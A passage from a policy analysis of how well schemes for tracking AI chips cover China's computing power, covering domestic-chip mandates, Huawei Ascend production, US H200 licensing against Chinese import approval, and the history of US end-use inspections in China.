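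Chinese policy does not explain all of the shift to domestic chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story from 2 December, reports that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers because new US rules threatened their access to computing power in overseas data centres. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them. ByteDance still had an Nvidia budget, so the ban reported a year earlier can't have ended its use of Nvidia chips everywhere.

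An outside tracker cannot see a Huawei chip, whichever government caused the buyer to switch to it. But Chinese mandates explain only part of the growth in domestic chips, which would probably continue if Beijing dropped them.

### How a mandate shrinks the tracked share

The effect on the evidence is easiest to see as a fraction. Let *T* be the computing power of the imported chips that an outside scheme tracks, *D* that of domestic chips and *S* that of smuggled chips. Then

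tracked share = *T* / (*T* + *D* + *S*)

Suppose a country has 300 units of computing power on tracked imports, 500 on domestic chips and 200 on smuggled ones. The tracked share is 300/1,000, or 30 per cent. The government then tells companies to buy domestic chips, and over time they replace 150 units of tracked imports with domestic ones. The total is still 1,000 units, but the tracked share falls to 15 per cent. The tracker can still find every tracked chip that remains, so its success rate does not reflect the fact that it now covers half as much of the country's computing power.

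The tracked share falls slightly less if the domestic chips are weaker. If companies replace each imported chip with one domestic chip of half the power, they give up 150 units and gain 75. The total drops to 925 and the tracked share to 150/925, about 16 per cent. The country also loses computing power, which Washington may count as a success even though it can observe less of what is left.

By contrast, if an order to remove smuggled chips led state-funded projects to replace 100 units of them with 100 units of domestic chips, *S* would fall to 100 and *D* would rise to 600, but the tracked share would stay at 30 per cent.

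*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the ChinaTalk newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China has about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legally imported chips, 904,000 of domestic chips and 452,000 of smuggled ones. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. A scheme that tracked every legal import would cover 25 per cent of the total of 1,816,000. ChinaTalk's ranges are wide, especially for smuggling, and combining their extreme values gives a share between 14 and 43 per cent. These figures leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

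Tracking now covers less than 25 per cent, because those chips reached China before any tracking requirement existed. Suppose Beijing admitted 200,000 H200s and a scheme tracked them all. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the tracked chips would provide 200,000 of about 2,016,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 per cent. That total includes the older legal imports, which nobody tracks and which would therefore need a separate term in the formula. This case is hypothetical because Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026.

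Chinese official statistics offer a partial check on the total. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. An H100 delivers about 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it assumes 16-bit numbers, or 0.8 million if it assumes 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit result is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million, but the reader did not say which format the figure uses, and outsiders cannot audit the government's count.

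### How many AI chips China makes

A mandate enlarges *D*, which outsiders can only estimate. Huawei's Ascend chips account for more than three-quarters of ChinaTalk's domestic total. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts the total for all Chinese makers at 1.65 million AI chips.

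Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce worldwide. If Huawei sold all of them in China, they would nearly double ChinaTalk's domestic total within a year. In the earlier example of 200,000 tracked H200s, the tracked share would then fall from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

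Memory is the main source of uncertainty. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another, and China produces little of it. Epoch AI therefore builds its estimate from the memory that Huawei can obtain:

- 750,000 chips with slower, more widely available memory;
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers supplied in 2025;
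- 240,000 with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 with HBM smuggled in 2026.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors. If those figures are wrong, part of the estimate of "domestic" output is also wrong.

Processor manufacturing seems less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced production lines in 2026. A wafer is a disc of silicon that yields many dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips. SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave all of that capacity to Huawei, but it has other customers, and Huawei could not get enough memory for so many chips.

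Analysts also disagree about how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, whereas Tom's Hardware places the version with slower memory, the 950PR, between the H100 and the H200. If each of the 750,000 950PRs counted as one H100, the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would rise from 880,000 to about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Performance in use may be lower than either rating, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

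Chip shortages also limit what a mandate can do. The sources in AsiaOne said domestic production could not keep up with demand. The US rule of November 2026 made this worse by restricting Chinese chip designers' use of TSMC and Samsung. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) expected that it could disrupt supply in the short term. A company that avoids Nvidia as instructed may therefore get fewer chips, or look for computing power abroad.

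### Ascend chips made in Taiwan

Some chips that count as domestic contain foreign silicon. The TSMC-made parts found in Huawei's Ascend 910B were part of a much larger supply. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which it calls a shell company. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies. The later 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million would make at most 1.45 million of those chips, nearly twice Huawei's entire output in 2025.

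Tracking finished chips would not have caught Huawei's use of TSMC dies. TSMC sold the wafers to a customer that was not, on paper, Huawei, and the dies became AI processors only after Huawei had them packaged with memory. A registry of exported Nvidia chips would not have listed any of them. However, TSMC's sales records were at least kept outside China, and they give investigators a quantity to start from.

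Chips that SMIC makes leave no comparable record abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign components in 2026 and rely increasingly on Chinese factories. Outsiders will then have to estimate its output from less direct evidence, such as factory capacity, the share of chips that work and memory supply.

### Where the removed chips went

Reuters did not report what happened to the foreign chips that state-funded projects had to remove. The owners could have moved them to a data centre that received no state money, returned them to the seller, put them in storage or sold them on the grey market. All are plausible, since the chips were new and in demand.

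The chip registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose would probably miss such moves, because these owners would have little reason to report them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. An owner reselling one would have to tell an American agency about a sale that the owner's own government had caused. The registry's last entry for a smuggled B200 would probably name a company in another country, and correcting it would mean admitting to the smuggling.

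Location checks would not necessarily help either. If a chip moves from a state-funded site to a private company in the same Chinese city, a check of which country it is in gives the same result as before. If the chip's licence named a particular user, the transfer could count as diversion under US rules even though the seller was following Chinese instructions.

The regulators who ordered the removals are likely to have the best records. To apply the 30 per cent threshold, they had to know how far each project had progressed, and they may have checked that the chips had been removed. They have no duty to share that information with BIS.

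### Whether a tracker needs to know the total

A scheme meant only to catch diversion does not need most of this information. BIS needs to know whether the chips it licensed are still with the approved users, and it can calculate that from the licensed chips alone. If 15 of 300 licensed chips are missing, the missing share is 5 per cent regardless of how many chips Huawei has made. A mandate that halves the number of licensed chips makes the job easier, because the same inspectors can check each one twice as often. The Chip Security Act is therefore no less effective at catching diversion when Tencent switches to Huawei.

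That is a good answer for enforcement, but a weaker one for judging export controls as a policy, so ChinaTalk argues that officials need a credible estimate of China's total computing power. BIS could eliminate diversion while Chinese production replaced every chip it withheld, and anyone looking only at the diversion figures would conclude that the controls had completely succeeded.

An international agreement to limit AI computing power would require knowing a country's total computing power from the start. Suppose the country in the earlier example agrees to stay at 1,000 units, of which the tracker covers 150 after the mandate. If it then secretly adds 500 units of domestic chips, it exceeds the limit by 50%, but the tracker's readings do not change. Verifiers would need production records from SMIC and the Chinese memory makers, or access to the data centres, and could get either only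 with Beijing's consent.

An agreement that covered only the training of large models might be easier to verify if Beijing kept imported chips for training and domestic ones for inference. If 250 of the 1,000 units did all the training and included the 150 tracked ones, the tracker would cover 60 per cent of the relevant computing power instead of 15. But only their weaker performance deters companies from training on chips bought for inference, and Chinese developers are already trying to do so. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, lists five models trained on domestic chips and describes a growing number of laboratories experimenting with moving earlier phases of training onto them.

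## Import approval by the receiving government

Import approval is the receiving government's permission to bring in a chip, separate from the exporter's licence. Since December 2025, a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's H200 has needed both. Washington has approved chips much more freely than Beijing, and this mismatch has left hundreds of thousands of them in storage. For most of 2026, the number of H200s Washington had licensed was a very poor indicator of how many were running in China.

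### The American licence

According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, President Trump agreed on 8 December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China, and set a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review only for chips that fall below two limits.

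One limit is a total processing performance of 21,000. This score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the length halves, so the score stays the same. A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000. The other limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second for data exchange between the chip and its memory. The H200's rate is about 4,800.

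A chip below both limits qualifies only for a review, and the exporter has to meet further conditions. The total computing power of a given model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped of that model to customers in the United States. To send 600,000 H200s to China, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.2 million to American customers. The exporter must also show that the exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

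The testing condition requires an independent laboratory to confirm, before each shipment leaves the United States, that the chips perform as the licence application describes. The laboratory can test a sample. It must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore have to travel to the United States before they go to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), they incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States, which is evidently how the US government collects its fee.

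The more lenient review applies only to chips shipped from the United States. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, BIS still presumes denial of applications to send the same chips to China from a third country or to transfer them within China. Routing the chips through the United States could help a tracking scheme, because someone could record the serial number of every lawfully exported H200 at an American port. The rule does not require that, and the laboratory certifies only the chips' performance.

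The customer checks are more extensive. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer screens its own customers. It must also list everyone who will use the chips remotely from China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is based in one of them. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass on model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model) to anyone the application did not name.

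These conditions give BIS more information about users than a location check would, but most of it comes from the Chinese buyer, through Nvidia, before the chips arrive. BIS promises to confirm the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", which leaves open how it would do so inside China. None of the conditions requires the buyer to prove later where the chips are.

### The Chinese approval

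In China, the decision appears to rest mainly with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. The NDRC approves every purchase case by case, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the electronics industry, may also have a say. Reuters asked both bodies about the imports in November 2026, and neither replied.

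Companies must tell officials how many chips they need and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which summarises reporting by the technology publication The Information. Officials worry that large imports would hold back China's own chip industry, and they have cited cybersecurity risks. But Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* attributes the decision to admit some H200s to concern about delaying Chinese developers, most of whom still train their models on Nvidia chips.

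The US published its conditions in six pages of the Federal Register. Outsiders know about the Chinese procedure only through unnamed people who spoke to The Information, the Financial Times and Reuters. When The Information's report appeared, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the politicisation of trade.

Outsiders do not know how the NDRC chooses between applicants, how long an approval lasts, whether a company needs approval for chips that it keeps in Hong Kong, or whether anyone later checks that a company is using the chips as it promised. The most important unknown for tracking is whether an approval covers particular serial numbers or only a quantity. Chinese customs officers could use a list of serial numbers to tell an approved H200 from an unapproved one in the same data centre, but if they had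 only a quantity, they could only count the chips and check whether there were more than the approved number.

### The H200 from licence to warehouse

The gap between export and import permission was visible from the start. BIS posted its rule on 13 January 2026. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), a short notice published the same day, cited a comment by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200.

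In May, Reuters reported that the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

The Information reported on 8 July that Chinese officials would let leading AI companies buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, according to the Financial Times. If all ten had licences of that size, Washington had approved as many as a million chips and Beijing was considering perhaps less than a fifth of them. For comparison, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times.

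On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that he was referring to both Hong Kong and the mainland. The next day, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the licences were reaching a wider group of buyers.

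The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that a few other companies were expecting similar shipments. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their US-approved chips off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong instead. Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s at the time, most of them made for Chinese customers. Lenovo, which builds the chips into servers, told customers in China that they could order again, although the NDRC still had to approve each purchase.

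By early November, the stockpile in Hong Kong had reached about 600,000 H200s, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. One source said several large internet companies had by then obtained about 10,000 chips each, and three said small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

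On 17 November, Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, announced that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products, including the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's refusal to admit the chips already in Hong Kong is an obvious possible reason, but Nvidia could have had others. BIS's shipment records would show the same drop to zero whether Beijing, Washington or Nvidia caused it.

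The published figures are hard to reconcile. If Kessler was right in July and the chips left the United States lawfully, nearly all of the 600,000 must have reached Hong Kong in less than four months. Nvidia's reported sales of $2.4 billion are too small for that many chips. They work out to $4,000 per chip, while Chinese companies have been ordering a less powerful Nvidia product at a list price of almost $12,000. Even at $12,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for only 200,000 H200s.

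Most of the stockpile may therefore still have belonged to Nvidia or its distributors in November, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high. Ownership matters for tracking because a chip still in a distributor's warehouse has not reached the user named on its licence, so checking that user's data centre would not show where the chip is.

### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

The less powerful product is the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with US export limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is far more than the $2.4 billion Nvidia had earned from licensed Hopper products in its latest quarter. The companies placed these orders even though the Chinese government was pressing them to buy domestic chips.

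The orders could matter more for China's computing power than the H200s. Three million cards would be at least 15 times the number of H200s that Beijing was considering in July. If each card had a tenth of an H200's arithmetic speed (an illustrative figure), together they would match 300,000 H200s. The cards would be less convenient for training large models, but companies could use them for inference and keep their better chips for training.

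A tracking scheme might miss these cards altogether. If they need no American licence, BIS will not receive a list of remote users or a laboratory certificate for them. A law that covers only chips above the licensing thresholds will not require location checks on them either. The share of chips being tracked would then fall, even though the new chips came from an American company.

The H200's history is also a reason not to treat orders as deliveries. Reuters's account does not show that Beijing will admit all 3 million cards. The same three companies have since begun moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, so they may also buy fewer cards than they ordered.

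### When one government allows a chip and the other forbids it

Since each government can allow or forbid a chip, there are four combinations. The table gives an example of each and the result a US location check would give, assuming the chip replies.

| | China allows the import | China forbids the import |
|---|---|---|
| US allows the export | An H200 that ByteDance received with both approvals: the check passes it | A licensed H200 that its buyer brought to the mainland without Chinese approval: the check passes it |
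| US forbids the export | A smuggled Blackwell chip that no Chinese rule keeps out: the check flags it | A smuggled Blackwell chip in a state-funded data centre that may use only domestic chips: the check flags it |

A US location check tests whether a chip is somewhere US rules allow it to be. Those rules allow a licensed H200 to be in mainland China, so the result is the same whether or not Beijing approved the import.

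A company might have an American licence for 100,000 H200s but Chinese approval for only 10,000. After it receives those 10,000, a broker quietly brings it another 5,000 of its licensed chips from Hong Kong. All 15,000 chips are now in a country and with a buyer that BIS authorised, so there would be no illegal diversion to report under the Chip Security Act, even though the company broke Chinese rules by importing a third of them.

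For BIS's purposes, location checks do not need to show whether China approved an import, because BIS has no duty to enforce Chinese import policy and its January conditions do not require a buyer to have Chinese approval. But the results can mislead analysts who use them to judge what Beijing is doing. If the checks found 15,000 H200s on the mainland, an analyst might conclude that Beijing had approved 15,000, even if it had approved only 10,000 and failed to stop the rest.

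Unapproved imports could also cause false alarms. A company that holds H200s against Beijing's wishes has a reason to stop them from replying to location checks, because each reply adds to a record of chips it is not supposed to have. If the chips stopped replying, BIS might suspect diversion even though they were still with the buyer named on the licence.

The chips that reached the mainland through intermediaries are harder to place in the table, because Reuters's sources did not identify who received them. If they went to companies with American licences, the imports may have broken only Chinese rules. If a licensed company or distributor sold them to an unlicensed one, the sale would also have needed a new American licence, which BIS would have reviewed under a presumption of denial. The chips would pass a country-level location check in both cases, and only user verification could distinguish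 between them.

Chinese officials might be able to help with some of these cases, but their interests differ from Washington's. They have a reason to look for H200s imported without Chinese approval, which BIS may not mind, but much less reason to look for a smuggled Blackwell chip that a private company is using to train a competitive model, the case that worries Washington most.

### Licensed and shipped, but not in use

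*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that US export rules still treat Hong Kong as part of China. For customs purposes, however, the city is outside China's border. An H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse therefore appears in American export records as having reached China, but it has not yet needed Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

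An estimate of China's computing power based on the American records would be much too high. The licences may cover up to a million H200s, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November. Beijing had probably admitted between 20,000 and 100,000, if "several" companies with about 10,000 chips each means at least two and no more than the ten with licences. A million would be 10 to 50 times the number admitted, and the Hong Kong stockpile alone is 6 to 30 times that number.

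The effect on the tracked share is similar. If the admitted H200s were added to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents, a scheme that tracked every admitted H200 would cover between 1 and 5 per cent of the new total. If Beijing also admitted all 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, the share would rise to between 25 and 28 per cent, even if Washington issued no more licences.

Idle chips also count towards the American limit on volume, because the rule counts exports whether or not anyone uses the chips. If Nvidia had shipped 1.5 million H200s to American customers, it could export 750,000 to China. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would leave 150,000 for later applications. By refusing import approval, Beijing can therefore limit how many further licences Nvidia could obtain.

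It is hard to tell from outside whether the chips have moved. Boxed chips cannot respond to a timed signal, and even after someone switches them on, timing can hardly distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen. A warehouse count would work better. A stockpile in a few warehouses is easier to count than the same chips spread over dozens of data centres, so the delay gives BIS a chance to record serial numbers, if it can get inspectors in. Lists of remote users are less useful during the delay because nobody is using the chips yet, and the lists may be out of date by the time anyone is.

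Companies could avoid the import decision by running the chips in Hong Kong, which the American licences also allow, but the city lacks suitable data centres and enough spare electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

The owners cannot easily sell the chips elsewhere either. BIS presumes refusal for transfers to other companies in Hong Kong or on the mainland. Since November 2026, it has also required licences for sales to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The owners could send the chips back to the United States, but they would have paid the tariff for nothing unless they could recover it. The chips are losing value as newer generations appear, but they still fetch high prices on the mainland's grey market, which gives the owners a reason to let some go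 there.

### The purchase requests that Beijing holds

If Beijing's approval procedure requires China's leading AI companies to state how many H200s they need and why, the NDRC has information that Washington lacks. A US licence gives the maximum a company may buy, which may be far from what it needs, and shipment records show only what Nvidia sent.

A company might ask the NDRC to approve 80,000 H200s for training a new model and get approval for 10,000. Chinese officials would know that it was 70,000 short, but BIS would know only that it had a licence for up to 100,000 and had received 10,000, which could equally mean that it had little use for the rest. Knowing the shortfall would help BIS because the companies furthest short have the strongest reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad. It would also help BIS judge how well domestic chips were replacing Nvidia's.

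Companies that expect to receive an eighth of what they request have an obvious reason to ask for more than they need, so the requests are an inexact measure of need. But Chinese officials can check a request against information such as the company's existing data centres and electricity supply, and can demand an explanation from its managers. BIS has to ask its questions through Nvidia or rely on what its officials can learn in China.

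BIS holds some information that the NDRC may not have, including laboratory certificates and records of Nvidia's shipments to American customers. Chinese buyers supplied much of the rest of what BIS holds, such as lists of remote users and descriptions of security, so Beijing could ask them for it. Beijing is therefore likely to get information more easily than Washington.

Together, the two governments' records could show whether chips have gone somewhere without Chinese approval, which neither set can show alone. If Nvidia has shipped 100,000 chips for a company and an inspector counts 85,000 in a Hong Kong warehouse, 15,000 have left. BIS cannot tell from its own records whether they all went to the company's data centres. If the NDRC disclosed that it had approved 10,000, BIS would know that at least 5,000 had gone somewhere without Chinese approval and could start looking for them. Some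 earlier export-control regimes linked the two permissions through import certificates, but the January rule does not require one.

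## Government consent to inspections

An inspector who counted the H200s in a Chinese data centre could find out things that licences and shipping records don't show, such as whether a company has more of the chips than Beijing approved. Inspection is also one of the few tracking methods that work on chips that are boxed or offline. American officials need the Chinese government's consent for each inspection in China, and Washington has been trying to obtain that consent since the early 1980s.

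### How an end-use check works in China

BIS does some end-use checks before granting a licence, to establish that the buyer is genuine, and others after the goods arrive. The later checks, which it calls post-shipment verifications, are the ones that could reveal missing chips.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the American side of the procedure. Analysts search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments. They then notify an export control officer, who visits the buyer, looks for the goods and reports back. An analyst recommends one of three ratings:

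- favourable, if the buyer is complying with the licence and US rules;
- unfavourable, if the officer found signs of a violation;
- unverified, if the officer could not complete the check, for example because someone restricted access to the building.

An unfavourable or unverified result should put the company on a watch list, so that BIS looks harder at future sales to it.

In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to agree before an American export control officer can make a check. The best public account of the current terms comes from a report released in December 2023 by Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The arrangement allowed only one full-time officer in the country and required Chinese consent for every check, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. Checks in China had to take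 place within 180 days of shipment, whereas officers in other countries had up to five years, according to McClafferty and Mince's *House 90-Day Review Report* (2023). McCaul was campaigning for tighter controls on China, but BIS could easily have disputed such specific terms if he had got them wrong.

The 180-day time limit seriously weakens chip tracking because chips stay useful for years. A company could keep its chips in place for six months and then sell them with little fear of a visit. The limit could also expire before anyone switches a chip on. For an H200 shipped on 1 August 2026, it would expire on 28 January 2027, when the chip might still be in a Hong Kong warehouse. An officer who went there in time could count the chip but learn nothing about its eventual user. The public descriptions do not make clear whether the limit applies in Hong Kong or would start again when the chip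 crossed to the mainland.

The ministry is also involved before the sale. An American exporter applying for a licence generally has to ask the Chinese buyer to obtain an End-User Statement from the ministry if the controlled goods are worth more than $50,000, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, an official guide for exporters. Five chips would exceed that amount even at $12,000 each, the list price of a weaker Nvidia product, so the requirement appears to cover any sizeable order of H200s. The statement is separate from the NDRC's import approval, and a company could have one without the other.

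The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the $50,000 threshold in 2007. Its *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) explains that the threshold was meant to make end-use checks easier to arrange under an understanding with the ministry. The ministry would already have a record of the sale when BIS asked to see the goods. American officials had learned in the 1990s that without such a record, a visit might not take place.

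### Supercomputers and the 1998 understanding

In 1997, American companies exported several fast computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress responded with a law requiring the Commerce Department to visit every computer faster than 2 billion operations per second that went to any of about 50 countries of concern. An H200 performs roughly half a million times as many operations per second, though on shorter numbers.

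*Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office), gives the results for the first year, November 1997 to November 1998.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
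| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, the department visited 103 of 199 computers, or just over half. It had the same staff and legal duty everywhere, so a general shortage of resources cannot explain why it made only one visit in China.

Not all of the 190 missing visits were refusals. For 105 of the computers, the obstacle was Chinese policy. Before June 1998, China did not permit such visits because it considered them an infringement of its sovereignty. That month, the two governments reached an understanding that allowed some visits, but only to computers shipped afterwards. Another 82 computers arrived after the understanding but without a Chinese end-user certificate (the forerunner of today's End-User Statement), which American rules did not yet require exporters to obtain. The remaining three requests were still pending. The Commerce Department fixed the certificate problem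 for computers shipped after 11 February 1999 but considered it futile to request visits to the earlier ones.

A House select committee that was investigating China's acquisition of American technology reviewed the text of the 1998 understanding and considered it close to worthless. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* lists the conditions on which China insisted:

- American requests were not binding.
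- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check.
- American embassy staff could attend only if the ministry invited them.
- The Chinese side would decide when a visit took place, and whether it took place at all.
- No visit could happen more than six months after the computer arrived.

A Commerce Department official gave the committee a more favourable account, saying that the ministry carried out its checks in the presence of the American commercial attaché. Outsiders could not compare the two accounts with the text because the Clinton administration kept it secret, telling the committee that China would object to publication. The ministry's office for these matters reportedly had a staff of five, so it could not have arranged many visits.

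The Commerce Department complained to GAO that the visits diverted enforcement staff from other work and would soon become impossible as fast computers got cheaper and more common. GAO was not persuaded, because the department could not name any other check it had dropped for lack of staff and had no analysis showing when the visits would become impossible. GAO also pointed out that the law still required a visit to every computer, including those in China that the department had given up visiting.

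GAO was more sceptical about what a successful visit could establish. Its 1998 report in the same series, *Export Controls*, had already concluded that the visits had limited value because they verified a computer's location but not how its owner used it. The department's instructions told officers to ask who had remote access and why, but the officers had no specific computer training and mostly had to rely on the answers.

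Still, visits could find diversion. Outside China, one uncovered two computers that a distributor had apparently sold on to a military user.

The ministry could sometimes supply information that a visit would not. The select committee describes a computer that a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold in December 1996, supposedly to one scientific institute, and delivered to another in Changsha. When an American official in Beijing asked about the Changsha institute, the ministry first denied that the institute had military links. It later told him that the institute did not exist, that the end-use statements were fictitious, and that the real buyer was a company with ties to the Chinese military. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997. An officer who visited Changsha might have learned only that the computer was there, not who had bought it.

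### The 2004 understanding

The two governments replaced these terms in April 2004. USINFO (2004), a US government information service, announced that they had agreed on procedures to strengthen cooperation on end-use visits and help ensure that the intended recipients used the goods as intended. The text of the procedures is classified, according to a 2008 GAO report. But the six-month limit that the select committee criticised in the 1998 understanding appears in McCaul's report as 180 days, so the 2004 negotiators probably kept it.

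Visits under the 2004 understanding depend on the End-User Statement. This caused a problem for the Validated End-User programme, which BIS created in 2007 to let approved Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licences. The programme was attractive partly because it reduced paperwork. But to review these companies on site, BIS had to rely on the 2004 understanding, which required them to obtain a statement for their shipments, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*.

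The same dependence on paperwork would limit inspections of AI chips. A smuggled Blackwell chip has no End-User Statement because nobody told the ministry about the sale. If the requirement still applies, BIS can use the understanding to ask about licensed chips, whose buyers it already knows, but not about the smuggled chips it most wants to find.

The Validated End-User programme is also an early example of bargaining over access. GAO recommended suspending the programme until China agreed to site visits designed for it. By mid-2008, BIS had reportedly stopped accepting new applications, and the programme nearly collapsed, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. China agreed to visits in January 2009, in another classified text, and BIS approved another Chinese company that April. The ministry had good reason to agree, since Chinese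 companies would otherwise have lost an easier way to buy American goods.

In the 1990s, refusing visits did not stop China from buying more fast computers from American companies. The select committee counted 23 exported to China without a licence in 1996, 123 in 1997, and 434 that companies planned to export in the first nine months of 1998. China was refusing visits for most of that time.

### The Unverified List policy of 2022

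In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy of using two existing lists to restrict trade when a government refuses inspections. Beijing had by then blocked every check for more than two years, as Kevin Kurland, a senior enforcement official, later told a Senate subcommittee. The Unverified List names foreign companies whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm. Suppliers cannot use licence exceptions for exports to these companies and must obtain a signed statement from the company before shipping. The Entity List is much harsher, because suppliers generally need a licence to send a listed company any American goods, software or technology, and BIS may refuse it.

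According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if it cannot complete a requested check within 60 days. If the host government is still preventing the check 60 days after that listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A committee of several departments makes the final decision, so the second listing is not automatic. But a company with no restrictions could still face that decision about four months after BIS requests a check because its government refused the visit, even if the company would have welcomed it.

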